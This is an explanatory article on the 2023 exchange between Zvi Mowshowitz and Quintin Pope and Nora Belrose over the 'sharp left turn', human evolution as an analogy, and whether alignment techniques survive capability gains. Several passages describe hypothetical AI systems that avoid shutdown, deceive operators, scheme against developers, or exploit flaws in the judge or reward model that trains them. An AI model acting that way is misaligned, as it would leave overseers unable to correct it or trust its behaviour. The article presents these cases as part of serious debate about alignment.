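# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose on whether AI alignment is easy

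## The people, the texts and the idea of a sharp left turn

In 2023 the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published replies to two texts by people who think that keeping advanced AI under control will not be very difficult. The earlier text is Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), a post about whether the history of our species tells us anything about the future of AI. The later one is Pope and Nora Belrose's essay "AI is easy to control". The dispute is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Pope and Belrose think the methods developers already use for this will mostly keep working as AI improves. Mowshowitz thinks those methods will break down at some level of capability, and that this could kill everyone.

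### The authors

Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, which includes a long weekly issue on AI news. He has a degree in mathematics, and before AI became his main subject he played the card game Magic: The Gathering well enough to enter its hall of fame. In *AI #41*, Mowshowitz (2023) called the problems of controlling advanced AI "impossibly hard" and the current leads unpromising. He sounded somewhat less bleak in *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where he gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

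Pope was a doctoral student in computer science when he wrote both texts. He had entered the field worried that AI would turn out badly, but his own research on language models eased the worry. In Oregon State University's February 2024 profile of him, *The conscience of AI*, he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. He is more concerned about what people will do with the technology: more effective censorship, control of AI by too few people, and a "values lock-in" in which social progress stops.

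Belrose is head of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI system, at EleutherAI, a group that supports open AI science (EleutherAI, *Staff*). Her earlier papers include a method for reading a language model's provisional predictions at each layer and an attack that beats a superhuman Go program by causing it to blunder (FAR.AI, *Nora Belrose*). In an exchange that Mowshowitz quoted, she wrote that some misaligned AIs were always going to exist, just as "misaligned" humans do, and that a serious attempt to prevent them would have raised the risk of tyranny.

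### Training, goals and generalization

The idea at the center of the dispute comes from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares explained it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) using an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulated worlds. Its staff describe an objective in English and train a system to pursue it. They also train the system to let certain characters, the "operators", remove it from a game.

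Suppose the system is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenMind's staff score what the system does instead of writing rules for how it plays. A procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then makes many small corrections to the parameters, each in a direction that should improve the score. SGD is the outer optimizer here, the process that shapes a learner from outside, as evolution shaped animal brains.

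An inner optimizer is a learning or goal-seeking process that an outer optimizer produces. If OpenMind's network came to plan ahead, weighing possible moves by how well they served some goal, many writers would call that goal-directed mind the inner optimizer. In a comment under Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Pope explained that when he discusses evolution, he instead means the brain's basic learning process, not the values and intelligence that grow out of it. He considers the closest thing in AI to be the training process itself, with its data, its architecture and SGD. So writers who mean the resulting mind compare SGD to evolution, while Pope compares it to the learning a brain does within one lifetime, and much of the two men's later misunderstanding stems from this difference.

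Inner alignment concerns whether the goals a trained system ends up with match the goal it was trained on. Suppose OpenMind gives a system points for leaving a game promptly when an operator asks. The system might come to care about doing what operators ask, or it might come to care only about points and leave because resisting an operator has never earned any. Either system would behave the same way in every training game and get the same score, so OpenMind can't tell from the score alone which one it has built.

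The difference would show once the system faced a new situation. Generalization is how far a trained ability or value carries over to situations unlike those in training, and abilities and values may not carry over equally far. If OpenMind put its game-player in charge of a real warehouse, the system's skill at planning routes might carry over while its readiness to be switched off did not.

### The sharp left turn

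Soares predicted that they would not. In his story, the OpenMind staff have an easy time at first. They train the system on moral dilemmas, and it learns the right answers as readily as it learns anything else. When they train it not to strip-mine in Minecraft, it stops. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities start to work far outside the games. Soares forecast that at that stage an AI would master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself, probably without any training on its most impressive feats. He wrote that its alignment would prove shallow and fail to carry over "in the same stroke that its capabilities leap forward".

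Soares predicts both a jump in general capability and a failure, during the jump, of the methods that had kept the system aligned. He expects some of OpenMind's training to last, such as training the system out of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, which is a reasoning error. But he expects the training to accept shutdown to fail, so that the system begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators if deception helps.

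His reason for the asymmetry is that good thinking is a kind of "attractor well". Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, so a system pushed hard enough will slide toward general competence from many starting points. Its goals can vary freely, because nothing comparably strong pulls them toward the ones its makers prefer. Soares adds that the slide itself does damage, because a system with almost any goal does better if it survives, so a more capable system has a reason to override the habits that made it easy to switch off.

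Soares said he was summarizing his position more than fully defending it. In his view, a language model that handles moral questions as well as other questions is little evidence either way. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and perhaps so could AI passing certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not say beforehand which thresholds. He also conceded that most of the early warning he expected had already arrived by 2022, so people it had not persuaded would probably stay unpersuaded until it was too late. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, notes in a later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, that Soares was elaborating on a point in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin".

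People who expect a sharp left turn cite human evolution because both halves of the prediction seem to have come true there. Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at passing on one's genes, directly and through relatives. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough in creatures that could not reason about genes. Humans now can, but they have not adopted fitness as their goal. They invented condoms, and they value good food for its own sake. Meanwhile, their abilities rapidly surpassed those of other animals. Soares cites airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, and a moon landing that did not require generations of selection for better rocket engineers. He calls human evolution the one real example we have of intelligence being developed. Pope replies that the jump in human abilities had causes that AI development lacks.

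### Why a fast takeoff is not enough

A fast takeoff is a very rapid rise in AI capability, whether or not alignment fails with it. If OpenMind's system went from mediocre to superhuman at most kinds of work within a few months, and still stopped whenever an operator told it to, that would be a fast takeoff without a sharp left turn. Alignment can also fail without a jump in capability, for instance if a company slowly trains a system toward a badly chosen goal.

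Pope relies on this distinction. He accepts that a fast takeoff could happen, either because AIs come to contribute more than humans do to AI research or because they seek out training data that gives them useful new abilities. He denies that either development would by itself defeat the methods that keep AI aligned. In his comment to Mowshowitz he wrote that "a sharp left turn is more than just a fast takeoff", since it also requires that existing alignment properties break. A finding that AI is speeding up AI research would therefore be evidence about a fast takeoff, but would not settle whether alignment survives it.

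Mowshowitz used the term more loosely. In his response to Pope he sketched a takeoff to vast superintelligence within a few years and said this seemed to him "a sharp enough left turn", a judgment about speed. In the comments he allowed that he might be using the phrase more broadly than Pope. He applied it even to individual people who, once they have the knowledge and opportunity, act in ways very unlike anything in their past.

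In a follow-up post, Soares listed the turn and the failure of alignment to generalize separately, as if "sharp left turn" named only the rise in capability. He stresses intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", of the kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack, more than speed. In a footnote to the original post, he says that he is not talking about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable, although that would be one way to reach such intelligence. Still, the alarming claim is that capability will rise and alignment will fail to generalize, and Pope set out to dispute that combination.

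### The order of events

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, opened an essay contest in March 2023 for arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe would be. Pope's post appeared in April on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. On 29 September, Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Pope's post, one of 135 submissions, had won one of the two $50,000 first prizes. The other went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an essay on what financial markets imply about the arrival of AI.

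According to Schukraft, the prize's judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and they liked some entries for arguing crisply toward conclusions they rejected. He added that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

The prize led Mowshowitz to write his response, which was out by 5 October 2023, when an issue of his newsletter linked to it. It works through Pope's post in detail, often quoting a passage and then objecting to it. Pope replied in a comment below, which he noted was longer than the piece he was answering. He began by saying that Mowshowitz had greatly misunderstood him, then laid out the structure of his original post and went through the objections. Mowshowitz thanked him and replied over several comments, which he said he wrote at "comment-speed". He accepted that he had read one of Pope's statements more strongly than Pope intended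 and had not fully had in mind a distinction Pope was drawing, but he maintained his main disagreements.

Pope and Belrose then published "AI is easy to control" in late November 2023 on AI Optimists, a new website they had set up. By 1 December, Byrnes had published a long reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. According to Byrnes (2023), the essay puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Byrnes was much more pessimistic, but he welcomed the essay as substantive at a time when he saw more and more ad hominem argument on both sides.

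Mowshowitz himself replied briefly on 7 December in *AI #41*, a weekly issue mostly about other news. He did not go through the essay point by point, writing that he did not know where to begin and did not believe his earlier exchange with Pope had got them anywhere. Instead, he said he strongly disagreed and referred readers to what he had written before. He thought a conversation was worth trying, especially in person, but had little hope for further written exchanges.

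Mowshowitz tried once more seven issues later, in *AI #48* in early 2024. He commented almost line by line on a discussion Belrose had with Yudkowsky and the researcher Jessica Taylor about whether trained systems come to pursue goals of their own. He doubted afterward that either side understood the other any better, and said he would scale back such analysis unless he saw progress.

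## Whether human evolution is evidence about AI

Pope agrees with Soares that human abilities jumped. He argues that the jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks, and so people forecasting AI should stop citing the jump.

### What culture changed

Pope begins *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* by comparing learning within an animal's lifetime with learning by evolution. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but Pope says this learning is lost when the animal dies. Only the genome reaches the next generation, and natural selection changes it slightly according to which animals had more offspring. Humans reduced this loss by teaching their children, which gives each generation some of what earlier ones learned.

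He puts rough numbers on the difference. He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time genetic evolution makes one. He also assumes that culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, which still leaves culture advancing roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

These inputs are guesses, but the margin is wide. On Pope's figures, culture would change faster than genes if it preserved more than about one brain update in a billion. A shakier assumption is that one brain update adds at least as much information as one generation of natural selection, which acts on a whole population at once. Pope thinks the brain update probably adds more.

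On this account, human brains had gradually grown larger or more efficient over a long time, but this had little effect while each person's learning was lost when they died. Once culture began to accumulate, people could pass on a huge amount of learning that would previously have been lost.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, considers this history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass on what they have learned, for instance when their young imitate them. Monkeys have "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do the same thing. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the cortex, which Kulveit takes as a sign that monkeys can copy a great deal from their parents. He argues that if passing on learning were enough to release an enormous reserve, other species should have released it long ago.

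In his replies to critics, Pope said that these other channels are already full and give each generation a fixed advantage over what its genes alone would provide, while human culture can carry more with every generation. He said he was not trying to explain why only humans managed this. Other things may also have been necessary, such as not living entirely in water, but he thinks any full explanation would still include the unused reserve.

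Kulveit answered that animals seem to stop when further learning is no longer worthwhile, well before the channel is full. He also thought the missing ingredient might have been a particular invention, such as symbolic language, which is more like new software than more data. He imagined a fantasy world in which our ancestors gain a large advantage by repeating a spell exactly 128 bits long. They could have had ample capacity to pass on the spell for ages without finding it. Pope's reply makes it plausible that a reserve was necessary, but it doesn't make it plausible that we would know beforehand how small a discovery could release one. Kulveit is equally skeptical of people who draw strong conclusions about sudden AI progress from human evolution, so his criticism does not particularly favor the pessimists.

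### Why Pope sees no such reserve in AI training

If AI developers worked the way evolution did, they would train millions of tiny networks with slightly different designs, delete them all, and keep only small adjustments to the design. In practice, they put most of their computing power into training one large model. SGD changes that model's parameters directly, so learning accumulates in the model they keep.

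Developers train each new model from scratch, which seems somewhat like the loss of learning when an animal dies. Pope answers that every leading model uses several times the compute of the one before, so there is not much to recover from older models. As a hypothetical example, if each model used ten times as much compute as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering all of it would be useful, but the gain would be far smaller than 100,000-fold.

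Pope also considered the compute that developers use to choose a model's design and training settings. OpenAI had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and he doubted that all the tuning used as much compute as the final training run. Researchers have also built two-level training systems on purpose. One, Model Agnostic Meta Learning, used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of that. Developers who want capable models therefore have little reason to build anything with a billionfold imbalance.

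This is decent evidence against a reserve like evolution's, but weaker evidence against other kinds. Kulveit pointed out that if a user explained something new to GPT-4, the explanation would not carry over to a new chat. He thought this showed how much more efficiently an AI could learn. Pope granted that AI training is not perfectly efficient, but doubted that it has comparable waste that someone could easily exploit.

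### Three conditions and a car company

To repeat the human jump for evolution's reasons, Pope wrote, an AI developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create a very obvious inner optimizer whose own training objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

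In humans, the inner optimizer was the brain's learning process. Its built-in rewards did not include genetic fitness, and natural selection did not correct people when they learned habits that led to fewer children. Pope thinks no sane developer would train an AI this way, even one who cared only about capability.

He illustrated this with a story about engineers who want to build cars that can carry very heavy loads. Someone warns them that such cars may explode, because cars made by an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers discover that "insane space clowns" ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. They have nothing to learn from the company except not to do that. Its crash data might mislead them into putting armor between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

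In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz objected to every condition. He argued that an inner optimizer would have the same effects whether or not anyone created it deliberately or found it obvious. He suggested that GPT-4 already simulates goal-seeking people to predict what they will write, and asked whether anyone had created those simulations on purpose. He did not see why the objective had to leave out human values, since developers were unlikely to hit exactly that target. He also did not see why the inner optimizer needed a billions-fold advantage, when being better at the relevant tasks should be enough.

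Mowshowitz thought an outer optimizer could supervise and still fail. Natural selection restrains cultures that produce few children, and he gave the example of monastic forms of religion, which limited their own size. But culture now changes quickly relative to a human lifetime, and he sees far more people in cultures that are bad at reproductive fitness.

In reply to the EVO-Inc. example, Mowshowitz also said that if a major corporation had really fitted landmines as hubcaps and still come to dominate the car market, he would want to know, because it would make him less confident that other companies notice obvious dangers.

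Pope replied that his list covered only jumps with the same cause as evolution's, and that Mowshowitz was reading it as a list of every way AI could become misaligned. He said Mowshowitz had made a similar mistake about EVO-Inc., because evolution is not a human organization and its failures are not evidence about how well human organizations avoid danger. Mowshowitz conceded that he had not fully had this distinction in mind. He still did not understand why the parallel required such exact conditions, and he noted that evolution does not do anything deliberately either.

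He was right about that, because whether a developer acts deliberately affects how likely the mistake is but is not part of the mechanism. The figure of billions is also higher than Pope's own arithmetic requires, since he credits culture with an advantage of only about 100,000 after its losses. Otherwise, Pope's reply answers the objections as Mowshowitz first put them, but it also makes the list less reassuring. It gives reasons to think that one particular cause of a sharp left turn will not recur, but does not address other causes.

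### How far the human case should move a forecast

Pope concluded that if we understand what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, we have no reason to cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop. Mowshowitz thought this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, because any two cases differ in some of their causes. Pope answered that in most pairs of facts, neither is evidence about the other, and gave the example of the dust on his pillow and the state of North Korea's nuclear weapons program. Mowshowitz accepted that he had taken the claim more broadly than Pope meant it, but thought evolution and AI had much more in common than the two facts in Pope's example.

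Pope also put the disagreement in terms of probability. Let G be the claim that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns, in AI as well as in evolution. Bayes' rule gives the probability of G after we observe the human jump:

P(G | jump) = P(jump | G) × P(G) / [P(jump | G) × P(G) + P(jump | not G) × P(not G)]

Pope reads Soares as saying that the jump was almost certain if G is true and almost impossible if G is false, in which case seeing the jump should make us nearly sure of G. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain even if G is false, because culture would have caused it anyway, so seeing it should not raise our confidence in G.

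The illustration below starts from a 20% probability of G and assumes the jump was certain if G is true. The 20% and the two middle rows are invented.

| Probability of the jump if G is false | Probability of G after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 0 (Soares, as Pope reads him) | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 20.2% |
| 1 (Pope) | 20% |

The 33% comes from dividing 0.2 by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, which is 0.6.

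Mowshowitz imagined a world in which civilization had developed through steady gains over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He thought it would be crazy not to worry less about AI in that world, and argued that our actual history must therefore be a reason to worry more.

Mowshowitz is right about the direction: if one outcome would lower our confidence in G, the other has to raise it. How much it does so depends on how likely the reassuring outcome was. In the row for 0.5, a world without the jump had a 40% chance, and seeing one would have cut the probability of G from 20% to zero, while seeing the jump raises it to 33%. Pope called the world Mowshowitz described nearly impossible. In the row for 0.99, that world had a 0.8% chance, and seeing the jump raises the probability of G by less than a fifth of a percentage point. If Pope is right,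 his title is only a very slight exaggeration.

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether that world really is nearly impossible. Mowshowitz said he could write a novel about it, in which people honor those who maximize genetic fitness and civilization develops slowly as a result. A reader objected that being able to write fiction about a world does not make it plausible. Mowshowitz made a better point when he suggested that Pope might already have absorbed the lesson of evolution from other sources. People who know how human history went can easily believe it had to go that way, so Pope's figure of nearly 1 may partly reflect hindsight.

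Kulveit's doubts matter here too. If we do not know why only humans took off, a figure near either 0 or 1 is hard to justify. An intermediate figure seems more defensible, and would make the human jump modest evidence for general causes.

Mowshowitz did agree that if the human outcome was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it instead of citing the outcome itself. Pope prefers this approach. He would build separate causal models of evolution and AI development, use human history to adjust whatever the two share, and see whether the forecast for AI changes. When he tries this, he gets only obvious lessons, such as that human-level intelligence is possible and that more optimization power brings faster progress. Under his model of AI, that last lesson implies that current trends will continue, whereas under his model of evolution it implies an abrupt jump, because culture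 released so much optimization power at once.

Someone can reject the comparison between human evolution and AI and still worry about AI. Byrnes, who is far more worried than Pope, argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that human evolution is not a great analogy for advanced AI. He proposes a different analogy, which he finds both reassuring and concerning.

### Genetic fitness and human values

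People who expect inner alignment to fail also cite the gap between genetic fitness and what humans want. They usually argue that evolution trained us in the ancestral environment and then deployed us in the modern one, where our goals turned out to differ from the training goal.

Pope denies that human evolution is an example of the failure that worries the pessimists, in which a single trained system behaves well on its training inputs and badly on new ones. He argues that a person born today was never trained in the ancestral environment, and that their brain learns throughout life from rewards and errors in the modern world. He regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, in which similar brains learned from different data, so he isn't surprised that they behave differently.

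In a reply to another commenter, Pope said that brains do not learn to pursue fitness itself because it makes a poor reward. Nobody can measure it within an animal's lifetime, and descendants arrive long after the actions that led to them. Brains instead reward earlier steps, such as sex. Pope compared this to a program that searches for a reward function F by training fresh models on F, testing how well they do on some other measure C, and adjusting F to improve the result. F may end up rewarding things that merely correlated with C in the original environment. Fresh models trained on the same F in a different environment could then do badly on C.

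He thinks AI developers have an easier job because they have more freedom in what they reward, and could even train an AI directly on estimated genetic fitness. He also considers human values a more promising target than fitness, since brains already acquire them through indirect rewards of this kind.

The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that complicated training data fits many possible goals and that most of them will lead to bad behavior in new situations, whether the training has one level or two. Pope's point about separate training runs is a good reason not to use humans as an example of this failure, but it does not remove the worry, because it does not show how often neural networks fail in this way.

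Mowshowitz objected that Pope's account is not reassuring even if it is correct. If humans are fresh systems, he wrote, then what they end up valuing depends entirely on the inner optimizer, and therefore on the details of the data and training conditions. AI developers will keep changing those details as they build more capable systems. Pope found this "baffling" and asked where else a system's alignment could come from, since programmers can only affect it through how they train the system.

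Pope and Mowshowitz used "inner optimizer" differently, which explains much of this. Pope meant the training process, which developers control, so they are in a good position if everything depends on it. Mowshowitz was thinking at least partly of the goal-directed mind that training produces, and if everything depends on that, the outcome rests with a mind nobody designed.

Their argument about supervision contains the same confusion. Mowshowitz had written that developers already seem to let the inner optimizer run freely. This is a reasonable description of a trained model in use, but not of training, during which SGD keeps correcting the network.

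Mowshowitz later admitted that he was probably still mixing up the two meanings. He remained uneasy, because he and Pope both believe that the details of the training data strongly affect alignment, and he expects the data and the power of the systems to change quickly. By then they disagreed about how well developers can manage such changes, and human evolution offers little evidence about that.

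### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

AI training has since come to look somewhat more like a two-level process. Many models now write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward the chains that lead to good answers. A LessWrong reader asked whether this makes evolution a decent analogy after all. A model can take many reasoning steps on a hard problem before training next changes its parameters, and the reader thought extremely long chains pretty much met Pope's three conditions.

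Another reader disagreed, arguing that developers can reward or penalize the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection responds to little more than how many descendants an animal leaves. The reader added that a model starts each chain of reasoning with what it has already learned, including some representation of human values, while a newborn has to learn afresh. But the reader expected developers to move away from reasoning in human language, which would make it harder to supervise.

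Pope does not seem to have answered the question. In 2023 he did discuss whether a model's learning within a single context, which does not change its parameters, could outpace SGD. He thought the two were comparable, to within about a factor of ten, and that in-context learning alone was unlikely to cause an explosion in general intelligence. His comparison with evolution was also about the brain's learning process, whereas a chain of thought is closer to the thinking people do with what that process produces.

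Reinforcement learning weakens part of this answer, because it carries the results of reasoning into the parameters. But it also means that SGD regularly intervenes, which natural selection could not do within a human life. A chain of reasoning with 100,000 steps would also fall far short of the 1.2 billion updates that Pope assigns to a brain in one generation, which is about 12,000 times as many, although a step of reasoning and a brain update are hardly the same thing.

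A closer parallel to culture would be AI systems that save what they work out on one task and pass it on to later systems. Pope described two routes to a fast takeoff, one of which was AIs that seek out or refine their own training data. He called this moderately similar to human culture but did not think it would produce a comparable gain. How large the gain could be depends on how much useful reasoning is now lost when a task ends because training never captures it.

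## Whether alignment holds as AI becomes more capable

Pope thinks AI could begin to improve very quickly without a sharp left turn, because developers' alignment methods would mostly keep working through the speedup. Mowshowitz expects those methods to fail if capabilities increase enough, whatever causes the increase.

### Two routes to a fast takeoff

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes two ways a fast takeoff could happen. AIs could do AI research, or they could seek out and refine their own training data. In the second case, an AI trying to get better at bioengineering might gather and analyze biological data in a cycle much faster than human science.

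Pope draws four conclusions from the difference between these mechanisms and human evolution. The takeoff would be less abrupt, because neither mechanism would suddenly release an optimizer several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it, as culture did. It would also be easier to manage, because both kinds of progress already exist on a small scale and developers can experiment on them. The new abilities would be less general. Humans became versatile by widening what they learned from, largely through science, so Pope sees no reason to expect an AI to suddenly become versatile without broader training data. Finally, he expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working.

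Mowshowitz disputed all of this in his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thought an AI that could do a human researcher's work, but at AI speed and with many copies running in parallel, would speed up development by orders of magnitude. He noted that OpenAI's Jan Leike was counting on something similar to help alignment research keep pace. Even if AIs took over research jobs gradually, Mowshowitz expected a period of months in which humans were mostly not involved. Pope conceded that his views on takeoff speed probably needed their own post.

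On versatility, Mowshowitz argued that humans repeatedly gained an ability, hit a bottleneck and used the new ability to get past it. He saw no reason AIs would not do the same. He thought that if human generality came from accumulated tools and training, that was, if anything, a reason to expect AIs to become more general.

He also objected that experiments on current systems are evidence about future ones only if the results carry over, so relying on them "assumes the conclusion". This is too strong as a general rule, because researchers can compare weaker and stronger models to see whether a problem is growing. But it is a good objection when the feared failure requires an ability that current models lack, such as reliably hiding a plan from the people testing them.

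### Eight techniques and eleven advances

Pope reasons that if AIs do the same kind of AI research as humans but faster, the question is whether the resulting advances interfere with alignment techniques. He listed eight such techniques and eleven recent capability advances made by human researchers, and said he did not expect catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs.

One of Pope's pairs combines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the Chinchilla scaling laws. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to score well with it. For a fixed amount of computing power, the Chinchilla laws recommend smaller models and more training text than OpenAI's earlier scaling laws did. A company that developed RLHF while following the earlier laws could still use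 the same steps after switching to Chinchilla, so Pope expects the technique to transfer pretty well.

Pope expects more trouble with RETRO, a design in which a language model looks up passages in a database. Switching to it might change which settings work best for RLHF, and it would give researchers another component to analyze. He thinks ordinary engineering could fix these problems. His main exception is interpretability, because tools for reading one kind of network may not work on another.

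These claims are mostly predictions, not experimental results. Pope suggested that researchers pick an alignment technique and a capabilities advance at random and measure whether they interfere, and he called this experiment very important. He did have some evidence from practice, since the developers of capabilities advances had made almost no effort to keep them compatible with alignment techniques, yet the techniques had kept working.

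Mowshowitz conceded that this was "not zero evidence", because the opposite result had been possible and would have been bad news. But the models all had similar capabilities, and the pessimists claim that alignment techniques fail at much higher ones. Many of the eleven advances also only make training cheaper or more stable. One compresses the information that processors exchange, and another lets a model run with less precise numbers. Pope's list is therefore better evidence about whether alignment survives changes in engineering than about whether it survives a large jump in ability.

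### When AIs choose the training data

Pope considers self-refined training data the riskier route. He thinks models get their values much more from data than from architecture, so an AI that keeps changing its data could drift away from human values through strange feedback loops.

Pope still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. Alignment techniques also work on language models trained on an enormous variety of internet text, so he infers that the odds of "any given subset" of that data catastrophically interfering with those techniques cannot be very high. He is less sure about the long-term effects of repeatedly training models on other models' output. He also expects progress to slow without new experiments, since it would be hard for an AI to master a new domain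 without data from it.

Mowshowitz replied that current alignment is porous and imprecise, and that this is acceptable only because current models are not very capable. He expects a more capable system to absorb everything in its data more efficiently, including the parts that now make little practical difference.

Pope's inference also has a gap that does not depend on future capabilities. A small subset of training data could do harm when a developer trains on it separately, after everything else, even if most subsets do no harm as part of a huge collection. An AI choosing its own data would also not sample at random.

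### Pope's protest

Pope objected in the comments that Mowshowitz had mistaken the purpose of these arguments. He said he was arguing that none of the routes to a fast takeoff would itself cause misalignment, and "emphatically" not that alignment is easy in general. A takeoff could still raise capabilities, and something else could then cause misalignment.

Mowshowitz accepted that he had misread a specific argument as a general one, writing that he "read this wrong and I'm sorry about that". He still thought Pope's four conclusions added up to something very close to "alignment is easy". He asked why one would analyze the past success of these techniques at such length if not to show that they would keep working.

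With this clarification, Pope's argument is easier to defend but does not rebut Mowshowitz's main claim. Mowshowitz restated that claim in the same exchange, saying he expects sufficiently large advances in capability to "inherently break our desired alignment properties under all known techniques".

A LessWrong commenter replied that nearly all the empirical evidence they had seen contradicted this. They wrote that more capable systems were easier to work with in almost every way, and that older techniques usually worked better on them. Another commenter asked whether this would still be true of a system scheming against its developers. They also thought it would be easy to construct a case in which the same training made a more capable model worse by over-optimizing an imperfect reward, but conceded that stopping training earlier would probably solve this on most tasks.

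Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured that effect. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model against an imitation, the original's score rose for a while and then fell. If the optimization consisted of sampling many answers and keeping the best, the original's score followed roughly this formula:

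R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimization has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β all the improvement is gone. But a larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one in these tests. The study therefore supports the worry about imperfect rewards better than it supports the claim that capability makes the problem worse.

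### A model and its judge

Pope and Mowshowitz discussed a similar problem in AIs that learn from their own output. Pope described a loop with a model M and a judge C, which could be another model, a person or a program that runs tests:

1. Train M on some initial data.
2. Sample many outputs from M.
3. Keep those that C approves.
4. Train a new version of M on them, and repeat.

As long as C can pick out the more capable outputs, each version of M should be better than the one before. Chess suits this loop because the rules determine who won, and so does mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Pope thinks most important domains lack such a reliable test. If people had an easy and reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better, he wrote, the world would look extremely different. In domains without such a test, C's scores eventually stop tracking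 real quality, and M stops improving.

Mowshowitz agreed that C is the weak point but expected the loop to do worse than stall. Because M is learning to satisfy C, he expected it to inherit C's flaws and ways to exploit them, and he expected later rounds to amplify these problems. To use the loop safely, developers would need a judge that M could not fool at any step, and he thought such judges would mostly be available only in rare domains like chess.

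Amplification would happen if C approved convincing wrong answers even slightly more often than good ones. Suppose M produces ten good answers for every one that is wrong but convincing, and C rejects everything else. If C approves both kinds equally often, about 9% of the approved answers will be wrong, and that share will stay the same each round. If C instead approves 50% of the good answers and 60% of the convincing wrong ones, the wrong share will rise to about 38% after ten rounds, assuming each new model copies the mix it was trained on.

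The two predictions can also both come true. C might evaluate ability well but motives poorly, as when a program checks only whether code passes its tests. M could then become much more capable while its alignment got worse, as Soares predicted.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by giving models tasks that people have also done and recording how long the people took. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow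 for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Success on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

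The companies also differ on whether AI is accelerating its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It thought AI was probably responsible for much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gave METR's range for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and concluded that "we are running out of time".

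In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. So Pope's research route may well have opened, though a twofold speedup is still far short of the orders of magnitude Mowshowitz had in mind.

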